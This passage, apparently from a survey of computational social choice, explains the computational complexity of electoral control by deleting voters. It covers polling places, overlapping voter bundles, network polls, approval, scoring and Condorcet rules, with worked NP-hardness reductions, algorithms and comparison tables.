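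With the numbers 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, S is 16, and the totals are 64 for r, 48 for p and 32 for s. If the attacker removes places whose numbers add up to y, r has 64 − 2y votes, p has 48 − y, and s still has 32. Candidate p catches up with r only if y is at least 16, and stays level with or ahead of s only if y is at most 16. The attacker must therefore remove places whose numbers add up to exactly 16, such as 6 and 10, which leaves all three candidates with 32 votes.

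Closing the further place doesn't help, because r has twice as many votes as p in every other place. Candidate p could then tie only if all six places were closed, and the attacker can close at most five.

In *A Parameterized Perspective on Protecting Elections*, Dey, Misra and colleagues (2019) record groups in this compact form and use a similar problem about sums to prove that choosing which groups to protect is NP-complete with three candidates. Large totals don't make the problem hard for an attacker who wants to stop the leader from winning by deleting a limited number of groups, because a computer can subtract and sort long numbers quickly.

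## Deleting voters who take others with them

Each voter belongs to exactly one polling place, but social ties overlap. A voter who stays at home may keep a partner and a neighbour at home too, while the neighbour's absence would affect a different set of people. Researchers have modelled such ties in two ways. In one, each voter has a fixed list of followers who leave with that voter. In the other, a poll spreads from friend to friend, and removing one person cuts off everyone the poll could reach only through that person.

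### Bundles that overlap

*Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* (Bulteau, Chen and colleagues, 2014) introduced the first model for an attacker who adds voters who bring others with them. For example, a television advertisement may bring out a group of people that includes some opponents, and a voter persuaded by a campaign may bring friends along for free. Each voter v leads a bundle, written κ(v), which contains v and v's followers.

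Kellerhals and colleagues applied the model to deletion. The attacker chooses at most k leaders, and everyone in their bundles leaves, however many people that is. A follower's own followers stay unless they also belong to a chosen leader's bundle.

- **Symmetric bundles:** if w follows v, then v follows w, as among close friends or office mates. The bundles can still overlap, because two friends of the same person may be strangers to each other.
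- **Anonymous bundles:** voters with the same favourite candidate have the same bundle and belong to the same bundles.
- **Arbitrary bundles:** anything is allowed. A celebrity may take fans along although no fan would take the celebrity.

If the groups are separate, the attacker can work out each group's effect once and add up the effects of the chosen groups. This doesn't work when bundles overlap. Suppose six supporters of a rival sit in a row, and deleting any one of them also removes the people in the neighbouring seats. Each of the middle four then has a bundle of three. Deleting the second and fifth removes all six, but deleting the third and fourth removes only four.

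These are the results of Kellerhals and colleagues for deletion under plurality. W[1]- and W[2]-hardness refer to the number of leaders deleted.

| Bundles | Largest bundle | Candidates | Constructive | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 2 | any number | P | P |
| Symmetric | 3 | two | P | P |
| Symmetric | 3 | any number | NP-hard | P |
| Symmetric | any size | two | W[2]-hard | W[2]-hard |
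| Arbitrary | 3 | two | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard |
| Anonymous | any size | any number | FPT in the number of candidates | FPT in the number of candidates |

Symmetric bundles of two are the married couples of the previous section.

### Why two candidates can be enough for hardness

Election problems with few candidates are usually easy to solve, but when deleting a voter also deletes a bundle of others, two supporters of the same candidate may not be interchangeable because their bundles may differ.

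The proof for arbitrary bundles of three reduces from the clique problem. To test whether a network contains a clique of h people, for any h above 3, it builds an election between p and a rival g:

- Each person in the network becomes a supporter of p, whose bundle contains nobody else.
- Each link becomes a supporter of g, whose bundle also contains the two supporters of p at its ends.
- Extra supporters of p, without followers, reduce g's lead to h(h − 1)/2 − h votes.

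The attacker may delete h(h − 1)/2 leaders, which is the number of links among h people who all know one another. A shared win is enough. Deleting a supporter of p directly never helps, so the attacker chooses links. For each chosen link, g loses one vote, and p loses one vote for each person at the end of a chosen link, even if several chosen links meet at that person.

| Links chosen | Votes g loses | Votes p loses | Net gain for p |
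|---|---|---|---|
| One link | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| All 3 links among three people | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All 6 links among four people | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| All 10 links among five people | 10 | 5 | 5 |

With h = 4, g leads by two votes and the attacker may delete six leaders. Six links among four people gain exactly the two votes that p needs. Six links that touch five or more people gain at most one vote. Five or fewer links also gain at most one, because five links touch at least four people. The attack therefore succeeds only if the network contains four people who are all linked, and the same counting argument works for every larger h. The first deletion always sets p back by one vote, so an attacker who judged each deletion separately would not make any.

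The number of deletions depends only on h, so the W[1]-hardness of clique carries over. The published proof also allows extra supporters of g without followers, but an attacker could delete those, so the network needs enough links to give g the required lead without them. Adding a separate network with many links and no triangles provides these links without creating a new clique.

The hardness proof is shorter when bundles are symmetric and can be any size. Let every person in a network support g and have all their neighbours as followers, and let p have a single supporter outside the network. For p to win alone, everyone in the network must be deleted, so the attacker needs k people whose bundles together cover the network. This is again the Dominating Set problem, which is W[2]-hard.

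### Small circles of friends

If bundles are symmetric and have at most three members, each voter is tied to at most two others, so the ties form separate rows and rings. With two candidates, dynamic programming can then find the best deletions.

Number the voters in a row from 1 to n, and define the gain from a deletion as the number of g's supporters who leave minus the number of p's supporters who leave. Let T(r, s, t) be the largest gain from at most r leaders whose bundles lie entirely between voters s and t. For stretches of up to nine voters, the computer tries every choice. It splits a longer stretch in two:

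T(r, s, t) = max { T(i, s, j) + T(r − i, j + 1, t) },

where i runs over the ways to divide the leaders and j over the places to split.

This works only if some best solution allows a split that no bundle crosses. If a voter in the middle stays, the computer can split there, and if neither of two neighbours is a leader, it can split between them. Otherwise at least one of every two neighbours is a leader, so the first nine voters include at least four leaders. Choosing only the second, fifth and eighth as leaders removes the same nine people with fewer leaders. Their bundles do not overlap, so the computer can split between them.

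The method takes at most order n⁵ time, and Kellerhals and colleagues extended it to rings by cutting each ring open. A smaller table would also work, because whether voter i leaves depends only on whether i or one of the two neighbours is a leader. A computer can go along the row keeping track of its last two choices and the number of leaders so far, which takes time proportional to n times k.

With many candidates, making p win is NP-hard even for these small bundles. The proof uses a version of 3-SAT, the problem of setting each variable to true or false so that every clause, such as "x or not y or z", has at least one true term. In this version, each variable appears in four clauses, twice as itself and twice negated. The proof represents each variable as a ring of eight voters. Four support the front-runner d, and they alternate with one supporter for each of the four clauses. Around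 the ring, the clauses alternate between those that contain the variable and those that contain its negation.

The attacker may delete two leaders per variable, and p catches d only if all of d's supporters on the rings leave. No bundle contains more than two of these supporters. The attacker must therefore delete two opposite clause supporters on each ring, which amounts to setting the variable to true or false. Each clause also has its own candidate, who starts one vote ahead of p and must lose a vote, which happens exactly when the chosen values make the clause true.

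Stopping a candidate remains easy because the attacker can again test the rivals one at a time. For each rival, Kellerhals and colleagues leave out of the row everyone who supports neither the target nor that rival. This can miss an attack, because a leader who supports a third candidate may take two of the target's supporters along. The method is correct if such voters stay in the row and their own votes count as zero. It then takes time of order m · n⁵ for m candidates.

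### Anonymous bundles and the conjecture

Under plurality, anonymity makes the problem much simpler. A leader belongs to their own bundle, so everyone with the same favourite has to belong to it too. Deleting one supporter of a candidate therefore removes all of that candidate's supporters, and possibly all the supporters of some other candidates. With m candidates there are at most m different bundles, so the attacker can try every combination of bundles. There are at most 2ᵐ combinations, or 1,024 for ten candidates.

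Kellerhals and colleagues instead use an integer program, which also covers a weaker form of anonymity, in which only voters with the same complete ranking must be alike. For each ranking, one yes/no variable records whether the attacker deletes a leader with that ranking, and another records whether the voters with that ranking leave. Ten candidates can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, so solving the problem can still be slow even though it is fixed-parameter tractable.

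Bulteau and colleagues studied adding voters to make a candidate win. They conjectured that adding voters to stop a candidate, and deleting voters for either aim, would behave much like that problem. Kellerhals and colleagues confirmed the broad pattern. All four problems are hard with two candidates and fixed-parameter tractable for anonymous bundles. The two-candidate versions are closely related because removing a supporter of g changes the gap by as much as adding a supporter of p. The problems are less alike in other cases. With symmetric bundles of three and many candidates, destructive control is in P and constructive control is NP-hard. If the attacker may choose any number of leaders, adding voters to make p win is still NP-hard, but deletion becomes trivial where a shared win is enough, because the attacker can delete everybody.

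Bulteau and colleagues also considered bundles of voters with similar opinions, where adding one voter brings in everyone whose ranking differs from that voter's by at most d swaps of neighbouring candidates. Adding such bundles is W[1]-hard even if all voters judge the candidates by their position on a left–right line. The problem is in P if the voters can be ordered so that the preference between any two candidates changes at most once along the ordering. Each bundle then consists of consecutive voters, so the attacker only has to choose intervals of this ordering.

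### A poll that spreads from friend to friend

*Voter Participation Control in Online Polls* (De, Dey and Sanyal, 2025) studies a poll on a social network. Someone posts it, friends who see it take part, their participation shows it to their own friends, and so on. An attacker persuades some people not to take part, which looks harmless, and pays a price for each. The attacker cannot remove the person who started the poll. Only the votes of people the poll can still reach are counted, and p must be the only winner.

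Suppose Ann starts a poll between p and g.

- Ann supports p, and so do Ann's friends Ben and Cara.
- Ben's other friends are Dora, Emil and Finn, who all support g.
- Cara's other friend is Gus, who supports g.

If everyone takes part, g wins by 4 votes to 3. Deleting one of g's supporters produces only a tie, so in an ordinary election the attacker would have to delete two voters for p to win. But if the attacker deletes Ben, who supports p, the poll never reaches Dora, Emil and Finn. Ann and Cara then outvote Gus 2 to 1.

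Unlike in an ordinary election, deleting one of p's own supporters can help p, depending on how the voters are linked. If Dora were also Cara's friend, deleting Ben would leave a 2–2 tie, because Dora would still be connected through Cara. Cutting Dora off would require deleting both Ben and Cara. Two deletions in a network can therefore remove more people than the sum of what each would remove alone, whereas deleting two overlapping bundles always removes fewer than that sum.

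### Why an unlimited budget does not make it easy

An attacker who can delete any number of voters, but not the pollster, could remove all of g's supporters, but some of them may be the only route to supporters of p. The attacker therefore has to decide which of g's supporters to keep as connections. De and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete even with two candidates.

They reduced from Exact Cover by Three-Sets. Take the sets A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {3, 4, 5} and C = {4, 5, 6}, and ask whether two of them cover all six elements. The network has the following parts:

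- A chain of 16 supporters of g, beginning with the pollster, leads to one supporter of p.
- That supporter of p is linked to three supporters of g, one for each set.
- Each element has three supporters of p, who are linked to the voter of every set that contains the element.

Both candidates have 19 votes. If the attacker deletes B's voter, the poll still reaches every element through A and C, and p wins by 19 to 18. Deleting A's voter instead cuts off elements 1 and 2, and p loses six votes. Deleting C's voter cuts off element 6, and p loses three votes.

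In general, if there are N sets and ℓ of them must cover all the elements, the chain has ℓ(3N − 1) voters and each element has N supporters of p. Candidate p can win only if at most ℓ set voters remain. Losing even one element takes N votes from p, which is more than the attacker can make up by deleting further set voters. So p can win exactly when ℓ sets cover all the elements. Since there are only two candidates, the destructive problem is also NP-complete.

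In other words, an attacker with an unlimited budget chooses the connected part of the network that contains the pollster and maximises p's votes minus g's votes. *Solving the Maximum-Weight Connected Subgraph Problem to Optimality* (2014) defines a more general problem, in which each point's weight can be any number, and shows that the version without a compulsory starting point is NP-hard and hard to approximate within a constant factor. This attacker could also use software written for the version with a compulsory starting point.

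### Trees with many candidates

A tree is a network without loops, so the poll has only one route to each person. Deleting someone also removes everybody further along the branch, so any two groups of voters removed this way are either separate or nested. On a tree, the problem is in P with two candidates, but constructive control with many candidates is NP-complete even with an unlimited budget.

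The proof again uses sets of three elements, with each element in exactly two sets. Each element becomes a rival of p, and there is one more rival, d. All of d's supporters stand between the pollster and the branches, where the attacker can't delete them without cutting off p's supporters too. Each set becomes a branch with one vote for every element, an extra vote for each of its own three elements, and one vote for p at the end. A further short branch gives p two votes.

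The candidate p starts tied with every element's rival. Cutting a set's branch removes one vote from p and one from each element's rival, or two if the element is in that set. So p gets ahead of a rival only if the attacker cuts a branch whose set contains that element. But d loses no votes, and has just enough to catch p if the attacker cuts more than ℓ branches, so d's support limits the attacker as a budget would. The attacker therefore needs ℓ sets that together cover every element.

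### The algorithm for tree-like networks

On a tree with two candidates, the attacker can work from the ends of the branches towards the pollster. Let D_v(t) be the lowest price of deletions that leave p with a lead of t among v and the people the poll reaches through v, given that v takes part. Before the computer considers anyone beyond v, the only finite entry is a price of zero for v's own vote, which counts as +1 for p and −1 for g. For each friend u further along, with price π_u, the computer then replaces D_v(t) by

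min { D_v(t) + π_u, min over s of [ D_v(t − s) + D_u(s) ] }.

The first option deletes u, which also removes the whole branch beyond u. The second keeps u, with a lead of s in u's branch. If everyone in Ann's poll has a price of 1, the table is as follows.

| Lead of p | Ben's branch | Cara's branch | Whole poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | – | – |
| −1 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
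| 2 | – | – | 2 |
| 3 | – | – | 4 |

A lead of 1 in the whole poll costs 1, the price of deleting Ben.

De and colleagues extended this approach to networks that are nearly trees. They use a tree decomposition, which covers the network with small overlapping sets of people, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree. Every link lies within some bag, and the bags containing any given person form a connected part of the tree. The decomposition's width is the size of its largest bag minus one, and a network's treewidth is the smallest width possible. A tree has treewidth 1, and a single ring has treewidth 2.

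The algorithm goes through the bags from the ends of the decomposition. For each bag it considers every combination of the following, and stores the lowest price that achieves it:

- which members of the bag take part,
- which of those members the links processed so far connect to one another, and
- how many votes each candidate has in each connected piece.

When the algorithm adds a link between two pieces, it merges them and adds their votes. When two branches of the decomposition meet, the algorithm combines their tables and subtracts the votes and prices of the bag's members, which it would otherwise count twice. The pollster belongs to every bag, so the poll can never reach a piece that has no member left in the current bag, and the algorithm discards that piece.

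For n voters, m candidates and width w, constructive control takes time

w^O(w) · n^O(mw),

multiplied by a polynomial in n and m. (O(w) stands for at most a constant multiple of w.) The number of candidates appears in the exponent because the table needs a separate total for each candidate in each piece. Destructive control takes only

w^O(w) · n^O(w),

again multiplied by a polynomial. The attacker tests one rival at a time, and the table needs only the difference between that rival's votes and the target's in each piece. For a tree with 1,000 people and ten candidates, there are at most 2,001 possible differences, but about 3 × 10²³ possible lists of totals.

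The destructive algorithm solves a slightly different problem from the one De and colleagues define. Their definition requires another candidate to win alone, but the algorithm checks only whether some rival gets more votes than the target, which can also happen when two rivals tie for first place. The algorithm therefore solves the usual version of the problem, in which the attacker only has to keep the target from winning or tying for first.

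Friendship networks are seldom close to trees. A group of mutual friends has to fit into a single bag, so 21 mutual friends force a width of at least 20, and the exponent of n grows with the width. De and colleagues leave open whether the problems are fixed-parameter tractable for the treewidth or, in the constructive case, for the treewidth and the number of candidates together. They also ask for fast approximation algorithms. For overlapping bundles, Kellerhals and colleagues conjecture fixed-parameter tractability when the number of leaders, the bundle size, the number of candidates and the treewidth of the network of followers are all small.

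The model also assumes that everyone who sees the poll takes part unless the attacker intervenes, and that the attacker knows every vote and every link. Real users ignore many polls, so an attacker might pay Ben to stay out of a poll that Dora, Emil and Finn would have skipped anyway.

Links between voters also matter in liquid democracy, where people may either vote or delegate their vote to someone else. *The Cost Perspective of Liquid Democracy* (2025) gives each voter one cost for voting and another for delegating. An attacker wants to make a chosen person a "super-voter", roughly someone who casts many other people's votes. Deleting voters to achieve this is NP-hard, again by a reduction from clique, and so is deleting voters to prevent it.

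## Comparing plurality with other voting rules

Under plurality, choosing which voters to delete becomes computationally hard when a single deletion takes votes from several candidates at once, as closing a polling place does. Under many other rules, a single ballot supports several candidates, so an attacker faces the same difficulty even when deleting voters one at a time.

### Approval voting

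In approval voting, the candidate with the most approvals wins. An attacker who wants p to win has no reason to delete anyone who approves p, because p would lose an approval and no rival would lose more than one. As under plurality, each rival r who is tied with or ahead of p must lose s_r − s_p + 1 approvals for p to win alone. Unlike under plurality, one deletion can remove an approval from several rivals. If two rivals must lose ten approvals each, the attacker may need anything from ten to twenty deletions, depending on how many voters approve both.

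Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete by a reduction from Exact Cover by Three-Sets. Bui and colleagues reduce from Set Cover instead, which also shows how closely an attacker can approximate the minimum. As in the proof for polling places, each element becomes a rival of p, but each set becomes a single voter instead of a group. That voter approves the rivals in the set. Extra voters all approve p and just enough rivals to give every candidate the same total.

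For the sets A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {4, 5, 6} and C = {1, 2, 4, 5}, two extra voters are enough.

| Voter | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | r₄ | r₅ | r₆ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First extra voter | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second extra voter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

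All seven candidates tie, so p wins alone only if every rival loses at least one approval and p loses none. The deleted voters must therefore correspond to sets that together contain every element. Deleting A and B works, since it leaves each rival with one approval and p with two. The smallest successful deletion is always the same size as the smallest cover, so a fast method for finding one would also find the other.

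The greedy strategy that solves plurality can fail here. Suppose the attacker always deletes the voter who approves the most rivals still level with p. The attacker first deletes C, who approves four of these rivals. That leaves r₃ and r₆. The only voter who approves both also approves p, so the attacker has to delete A and B as well, making three deletions instead of two.

Stopping the leader remains easy under approval voting. Hemaspaandra and colleagues showed that the attacker can find the runner-up and delete voters who approve the leader but not the runner-up, as many as the difference between the two candidates' approval totals. Only one rival has to catch up, so it doesn't matter how the deletions affect the other candidates.

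### How close an attacker can get under approval voting

By a standard result on covering problems, the greedy strategy never deletes more than 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t times the minimum number of voters, where t is the number of rivals who have to lose approvals. This factor grows like the natural logarithm of t and is about 2.9 for ten such rivals and 7.5 for a thousand.

Bui and colleagues obtained a guarantee of the same order for voters with different weights. They write the attacker's problem as an integer program, with a variable x_v that is 1 if the attacker deletes voter v and 0 otherwise:

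minimise Σ x_v, subject to Σ w_v x_v ≥ s_r − s_p + 1 for each rival r who is level with p or ahead.

The second sum runs over the voters who approve r but not p, and w_v is the weight of voter v. Under plurality each voter appears in only one of these conditions, so the program splits into a separate problem for each rival. It does not generally split under approval voting, because a voter can appear in several conditions. A polynomial-time algorithm can solve programs of this kind to within a factor of order ln m of the minimum, where m is the number of candidates.

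No polynomial-time algorithm can improve on this upper bound by more than a constant factor unless P = NP. The same limit holds for Set Cover, and it carries over because the reduction preserves the size of every solution. Bui and colleagues assume that p must win alone, and they credit Bredereck and colleagues with essentially the same upper bound for the case where p may tie for first.

The guarantee matters little in an election with ten candidates, because the attacker can use Bredereck and colleagues' exact method for small numbers of candidates. The guarantee is more useful when a group approves items from a long list.

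### Two approvals or three

Scoring rules show exactly how much a ballot can do before deletion becomes hard. A scoring rule has a list of points for each number of candidates, called its scoring vector, and a voter's first choice gets the first number on the list, the second choice gets the second, and so on. These are the best-known examples:

- **k-approval** has the vector (1, …, 1, 0, …, 0) with k ones, so each voter supports exactly k candidates. Plurality is 1-approval.
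- **k-veto** has the vector (1, …, 1, 0, …, 0) with k zeros, so each voter opposes exactly k candidates.
- **Borda's rule** has the vector (m − 1, m − 2, …, 1, 0).

Under 2-approval, a voter who doesn't support p supports two rivals. Deleting that voter has the same effect as removing a married couple from a plurality election, so the attacker can find the smallest deletion with the same matching method. Under 3-approval, each such voter supports three rivals, so voters can represent the triples in Exact Cover by Three-Sets, which makes the deletion problem NP-complete.

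Adding voters under 3-approval is nevertheless in P. An attacker adds only voters who support p, and each of them supports just two rivals. Suppose the attacker adds exactly k voters and a shared win is enough. Then p's score rises from s_p to s_p + k, so a rival r with score s_r can appear on at most s_p + k − s_r of the new ballots. The attacker needs k available voters whose ballots together stay within these limits. If each voter is treated as an edge between the two rivals they support, this is again a matching problem. Under 4-approval, each useful new voter supports three rivals, and adding voters becomes NP-complete too.

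The difference arises because a voter worth adding gives one of three approvals to p, while a voter worth deleting gives all three to p's rivals. Bui and colleagues cite this case, which Lin settled, to warn against assuming that adding and deleting voters are equally hard because they seem symmetric.

Deleting voters under 3-approval is equivalent to adding voters under 3-veto. Deleting a ballot changes the gaps between candidates just as adding an opposite ballot would, where the opposite ballot's scoring vector has the points in reverse order with their signs changed. For 3-approval this gives (0, …, 0, −1, −1, −1), which is 3-veto with every number lowered by one. So deleting voters under 3-approval is hard, as is adding them under 3-veto, while deleting voters under 3-veto is as easy as adding them under 3-approval.

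### The line through all pure scoring rules

*Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules* (Hemaspaandra and Schnoor, 2016) sorts all *pure* scoring rules into easy and hard ones. A rule is pure if removing one number from its scoring vector for m + 1 candidates always gives its vector for m candidates. Borda's rule is pure, since dropping the 3 from (3, 2, 1, 0) leaves (2, 1, 0). A rule that used plurality for even numbers of candidates and veto for odd numbers would not be pure.

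Their theorem covers pure rules whose points are rational numbers computable in polynomial time, and a tie for first counts as a win. Constructive control by deleting voters is in P if the rule is equivalent to one of the following, and NP-complete otherwise.

| Rule | Scoring vector | What a useful deletion does, relative to the other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | (1, 0, …, 0) | One rival loses a point |
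| 2-approval | (1, 1, 0, …, 0) | Two rivals lose a point each |
| Generalised 2-veto | (0, …, 0, −β, −α), with α ≥ β ≥ 0 | p gains points, and at most one rival does |
| 3-veto | (1, …, 1, 0, 0, 0) | p and two rivals gain a point each |
| No common name | (2, 1, …, 1, 0) | One candidate loses a point and another gains one |

Two vectors are equivalent if you can get one from the other by multiplying by a positive number and then adding a constant, which never changes who wins. The theorem requires equivalence for all but finitely many numbers of candidates. Generalised 2-veto includes ordinary veto (β = 0), 2-veto (α = β) and the trivial rule under which everyone always ties (α = β = 0).

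In all the easy cases, a useful deletion changes the standing of at most two rivals, and if it changes two, it changes them by equal amounts. Every other pure rule breaks this pattern. Under 3-approval and 4-veto, a deletion can affect three rivals. Under the rule (2, 1, 0, …, 0), it affects only two, but one loses twice as many points as the other, which is enough to make the problem NP-complete. Borda's rule departs much further from the pattern, because almost every candidate gets a different number of points from each ballot.

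Ordinary veto is even simpler than plurality. The candidate with the fewest vetoes wins, so the attacker deletes voters who veto p until no rival has fewer vetoes than p. Each deletion helps p against every rival at once, so the number of deletions p needs to share the win is the largest single deficit instead of the sum of the deficits.

All the NP-complete cases need an unlimited number of candidates, since Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra's method solves the problem for any fixed number.

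Hardness is more difficult to prove for deleting voters than for adding them. An attacker who adds voters can't remove existing ballots, so a proof can use those ballots to set up any scores it needs. If the attacker can delete any voter, the proof has to include some voters who are unattractive to delete. In the approval election above, the two extra voters are unattractive because they approve p. Such voters are harder to design under a scoring rule, because each ballot must also award the prescribed points to every candidate. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor found that exactly the same pure rules are easy whether or not an official list protects some voters from deletion.

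Bribery is easy for the same rules, but protecting some voters does change its complexity. Under the rule (0, …, 0, −1, −2), bribery is in P if the attacker may bribe any voter and NP-complete if some voters are off limits.

### Condorcet voting

Under Condorcet voting, a voter who helps p in one head-to-head contest may hurt p in another, so the attacker cannot divide the voters into supporters and opponents of p.

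Bui and colleagues proved that finding *any* successful deletion is NP-complete, even if the attacker may delete any number of voters. This surprised them, because under many rules an unlimited attacker has an obvious strategy. Under plurality and approval voting, for example, deleting everyone who doesn't support p makes p the sole winner if any deletion can. Under Condorcet voting, deleting everybody leaves no winner.

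The proof is a reduction from Hitting Set. Suppose an organiser wants to know whether one interpreter can cover two languages. Ines and Jo speak the first language, and Jo and Karl speak the second. The election has a candidate for each language, L₁ and L₂, along with p and three auxiliary candidates, d₁, d₂ and e. There are five voters, and these are the candidates each prefers to p.

| Voter | Candidates ranked above p |
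|---|---|
| Voter 1 | L₁, L₂, d₂ |
| Voter 2 | d₁ |
| Ines | L₂, e |
| Jo | e |
| Karl | L₁, e |

The attacker's choices narrow down step by step:

1. **Voters 1 and 2 must stay.** If Voter 1 leaves, every remaining voter ranks exactly one of d₁ and e above p. Each vote that helps p against one of them hurts p against the other, so p can't beat both. Deleting Voter 2 causes the same problem with d₂ and e.
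2. **At most one interpreter can stay.** Voters 1 and 2 prefer p to e, and all three interpreters prefer e to p.
3. **At least one interpreter must stay.** Voters 1 and 2 disagree about p and d₁, so p needs another vote to beat d₁.
4. **The interpreter who stays must speak both languages.** Voters 1 and 2 also disagree about p and each language's candidate. The interpreter's vote decides the contest, and it goes to p only if the interpreter speaks that language.

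The attacker therefore has to delete Ines and Karl and keep Jo. In general, if the organiser may hire k interpreters, the election has k + 1 voters who must stay, and exactly k of the interpreters must stay with them. Finding a successful attack is the same as finding a suitable team of interpreters.

This also means that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any approximation ratio unless P = NP. An approximation algorithm may delete more voters than necessary, but it must return a successful attack whenever one exists, so it would solve an NP-complete problem.

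The proof, however, depends on an example in which no voter ranks p first. If even one voter ranked p first, the attacker could make p win by deleting everyone else, so some successful attack would be easy to find. The result therefore does not rule out approximation algorithms that work only for candidates with at least one first-place vote.

Finding which voters to delete to stop a Condorcet winner is computationally easy. Hemaspaandra and colleagues' method finds the opponent who comes closest to the winner in a head-to-head vote, then deletes enough voters who prefer the winner to that opponent to produce a tie. If the winner beats this opponent by 55 votes to 45, ten deletions are enough.

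### A rule that counts deletions

Condorcet voting often produces no winner, so several rules extend it by electing the candidate who comes closest to being a Condorcet winner. Young's rule, which H. Peyton Young proposed in 1977, scores each candidate by the smallest number of voters who must be deleted to make that candidate a Condorcet winner, and elects the candidate with the lowest score.

Plurality can also be defined by deletions, but a computer can find how many each candidate needs just by counting votes. Young's rule requires an NP-hard calculation for each candidate and then a comparison of the results. Hemaspaandra and colleagues note that determining the rule's winners is hard for *parallel access to NP*. This class contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve if it could submit one batch of questions from NP and get all the answers at once. It includes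 all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger.

Under Young's rule, unlike the other rules here, an attacker may therefore be unable to work out who wins even after choosing which voters to delete. The control problem is at least as hard as finding the winner, because with a limit of zero deletions it is the question of whether p has won.

### Where plurality is the harder rule to attack

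Of the three main rules, plurality is the easiest to attack by deleting voters but the hardest to attack by changing the candidates. The table combines Hemaspaandra and colleagues' results with those of Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick. In each cell, the first entry is for making p the sole winner and the second is for stopping p from winning alone. "Hard" means NP-complete.

| Attack | Plurality | Approval | Condorcet |
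|---|---|---|---|
| Delete voters | easy / easy | hard / easy | hard / easy |
| Add voters | easy / easy | hard / easy | hard / easy |
| Split voters, ties eliminate | easy / easy | hard / easy | hard / easy |
| Split voters, ties advance | hard / hard | hard / easy | hard / easy |
| Delete candidates | hard / hard | easy / immune | easy / immune |
| Add candidates | hard / hard | immune / easy | immune / easy |
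| Split candidates, ties eliminate | hard / hard | easy / immune | easy / immune |
| Split candidates, ties advance | hard / hard | immune / immune | easy / immune |

(The rule for ties makes no difference under Condorcet voting, which never has more than one winner.)

Under approval voting, a candidate's total does not depend on who else is running, so an attacker who wants p to win by deleting candidates removes every rival with at least as many approvals as p. Head-to-head results don't depend on the other candidates either, so under Condorcet voting the attacker removes everyone who beats or ties with p. Under plurality, a deleted candidate's votes go to other candidates, and the attacker has to predict which ones.

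Suppose candidate p needs two more votes to win. One voter ranks a and b above p, a second ranks b and c above p, and a third ranks d and e above p. Each will vote for p only after the attacker deletes every candidate they rank above p. Winning over the first two voters takes three deletions because both prefer b to p, while winning over the first and third takes four. In general, the attacker wants to find a given number of voters who together rank as few different candidates as possible above p, which is the Minimum k-Union problem.

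Bui and colleagues used it to study how well an attacker can approximate the smallest number of candidates to delete. Deleting all of p's rivals always works and gives a ratio of at most m. They also showed that no fast algorithm can achieve a ratio below order m^(1/4), assuming a conjecture about how hard it is to detect unusually dense parts of random networks. That still leaves a wide range. Their results for the two kinds of constructive deletion are almost the reverse of each other:

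| What the attacker deletes | Plurality | Approval | Condorcet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Exact minimum | Within a factor of order ln m | No guarantee possible unless P = NP |
| Candidates | Within a factor of m | Exact minimum | Exact minimum |

If the attacker instead wants to stop p by deleting other candidates, the problem cannot be approximated at all under plurality unless P = NP. Bui and colleagues adapted the Hitting Set construction for candidate deletion to show that finding any successful set of candidates, regardless of its size, is NP-complete.

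### Splitting the voters

When the chair splits the voters into two groups, whose winners meet in a final in which everybody votes, ties can greatly affect the result. Hemaspaandra and colleagues give an example with five voters, of whom two support a, two support b and one supports c. The chair puts c's supporter in one group and everyone else in the other. If tied candidates are eliminated, neither a nor b reaches the final, and c wins it unopposed. An attacker who could only delete voters would have to delete all four of the others to make c the sole winner.

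This version is easy for the chair to plan because each group sends at most one candidate to the final. A computer can check each possible pair of finalists to see whether some division of the voters produces it.

If tied candidates all advance, the chair can send almost any set of candidates to the final, because a group with one supporter of each chosen candidate produces a tie among exactly those candidates. The chair's problem then amounts to choosing which candidates take part. Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved this problem NP-complete with the same construction they used for deleting candidates.

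Approximation does not help in any of the hard cases where the chair splits voters or candidates. The problem requires only that the division produce the desired winner and sets no limit on the division's size, so, as Bui and colleagues point out, an approximate solution would be an exact one.

### Whether these are really different attacks

Two types of control can be defined differently and still succeed in exactly the same elections. In *Separating and Collapsing Electoral Control Types*, Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2023) examined 44 standard types, which combine eleven attacks, two aims and two ways of counting ties. They compared only types that take the same input, which left 322 pairs. Under plurality, seven of these pairs succeed in exactly the same elections, and the other 315 differ.

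All seven identical pairs involve splitting the *candidates* to stop p from winning. In one attack, a first group of candidates holds a preliminary election and its winner faces everyone in the second group. In another, both groups hold preliminary elections. If tied candidates are eliminated, the two attacks are equivalent. Either one can succeed exactly when p is not the sole winner within some set of candidates that includes p, because the chair can make that set a preliminary group and so eliminate p. Researchers had studied these attacks separately for years and, as Carleton and colleagues point out, had proved the same results twice.

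Deleting voters is not identical to any other type under plurality. The natural comparison is with deleting candidates, since in both cases the input is an election, a candidate and a limit. Chavrimootoo and colleagues proved in 2026 that neither constructive attack can replace the other under any rule that satisfies the majority criterion, meaning that a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first always wins alone. Plurality satisfies it, and their two examples are small:

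- **Only deleting candidates works.** Two voters both rank a above b, and the attacker may make one deletion. Deleting candidate a makes b the winner, but deleting one voter leaves another who votes for a.
- **Only deleting voters works.** Two voters have the ranking a, b, c, d, and a third has the ranking d, a, b, c. The attacker may make two deletions and wants d to win. Deleting the first two voters achieves this. Deleting any two of the candidates a, b and c leaves the third with two votes to d's one.

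The destructive attacks also have different results in the second election. Deleting the first two voters stops candidate a from winning, but deleting any two candidates other than a does not, because a keeps a majority.

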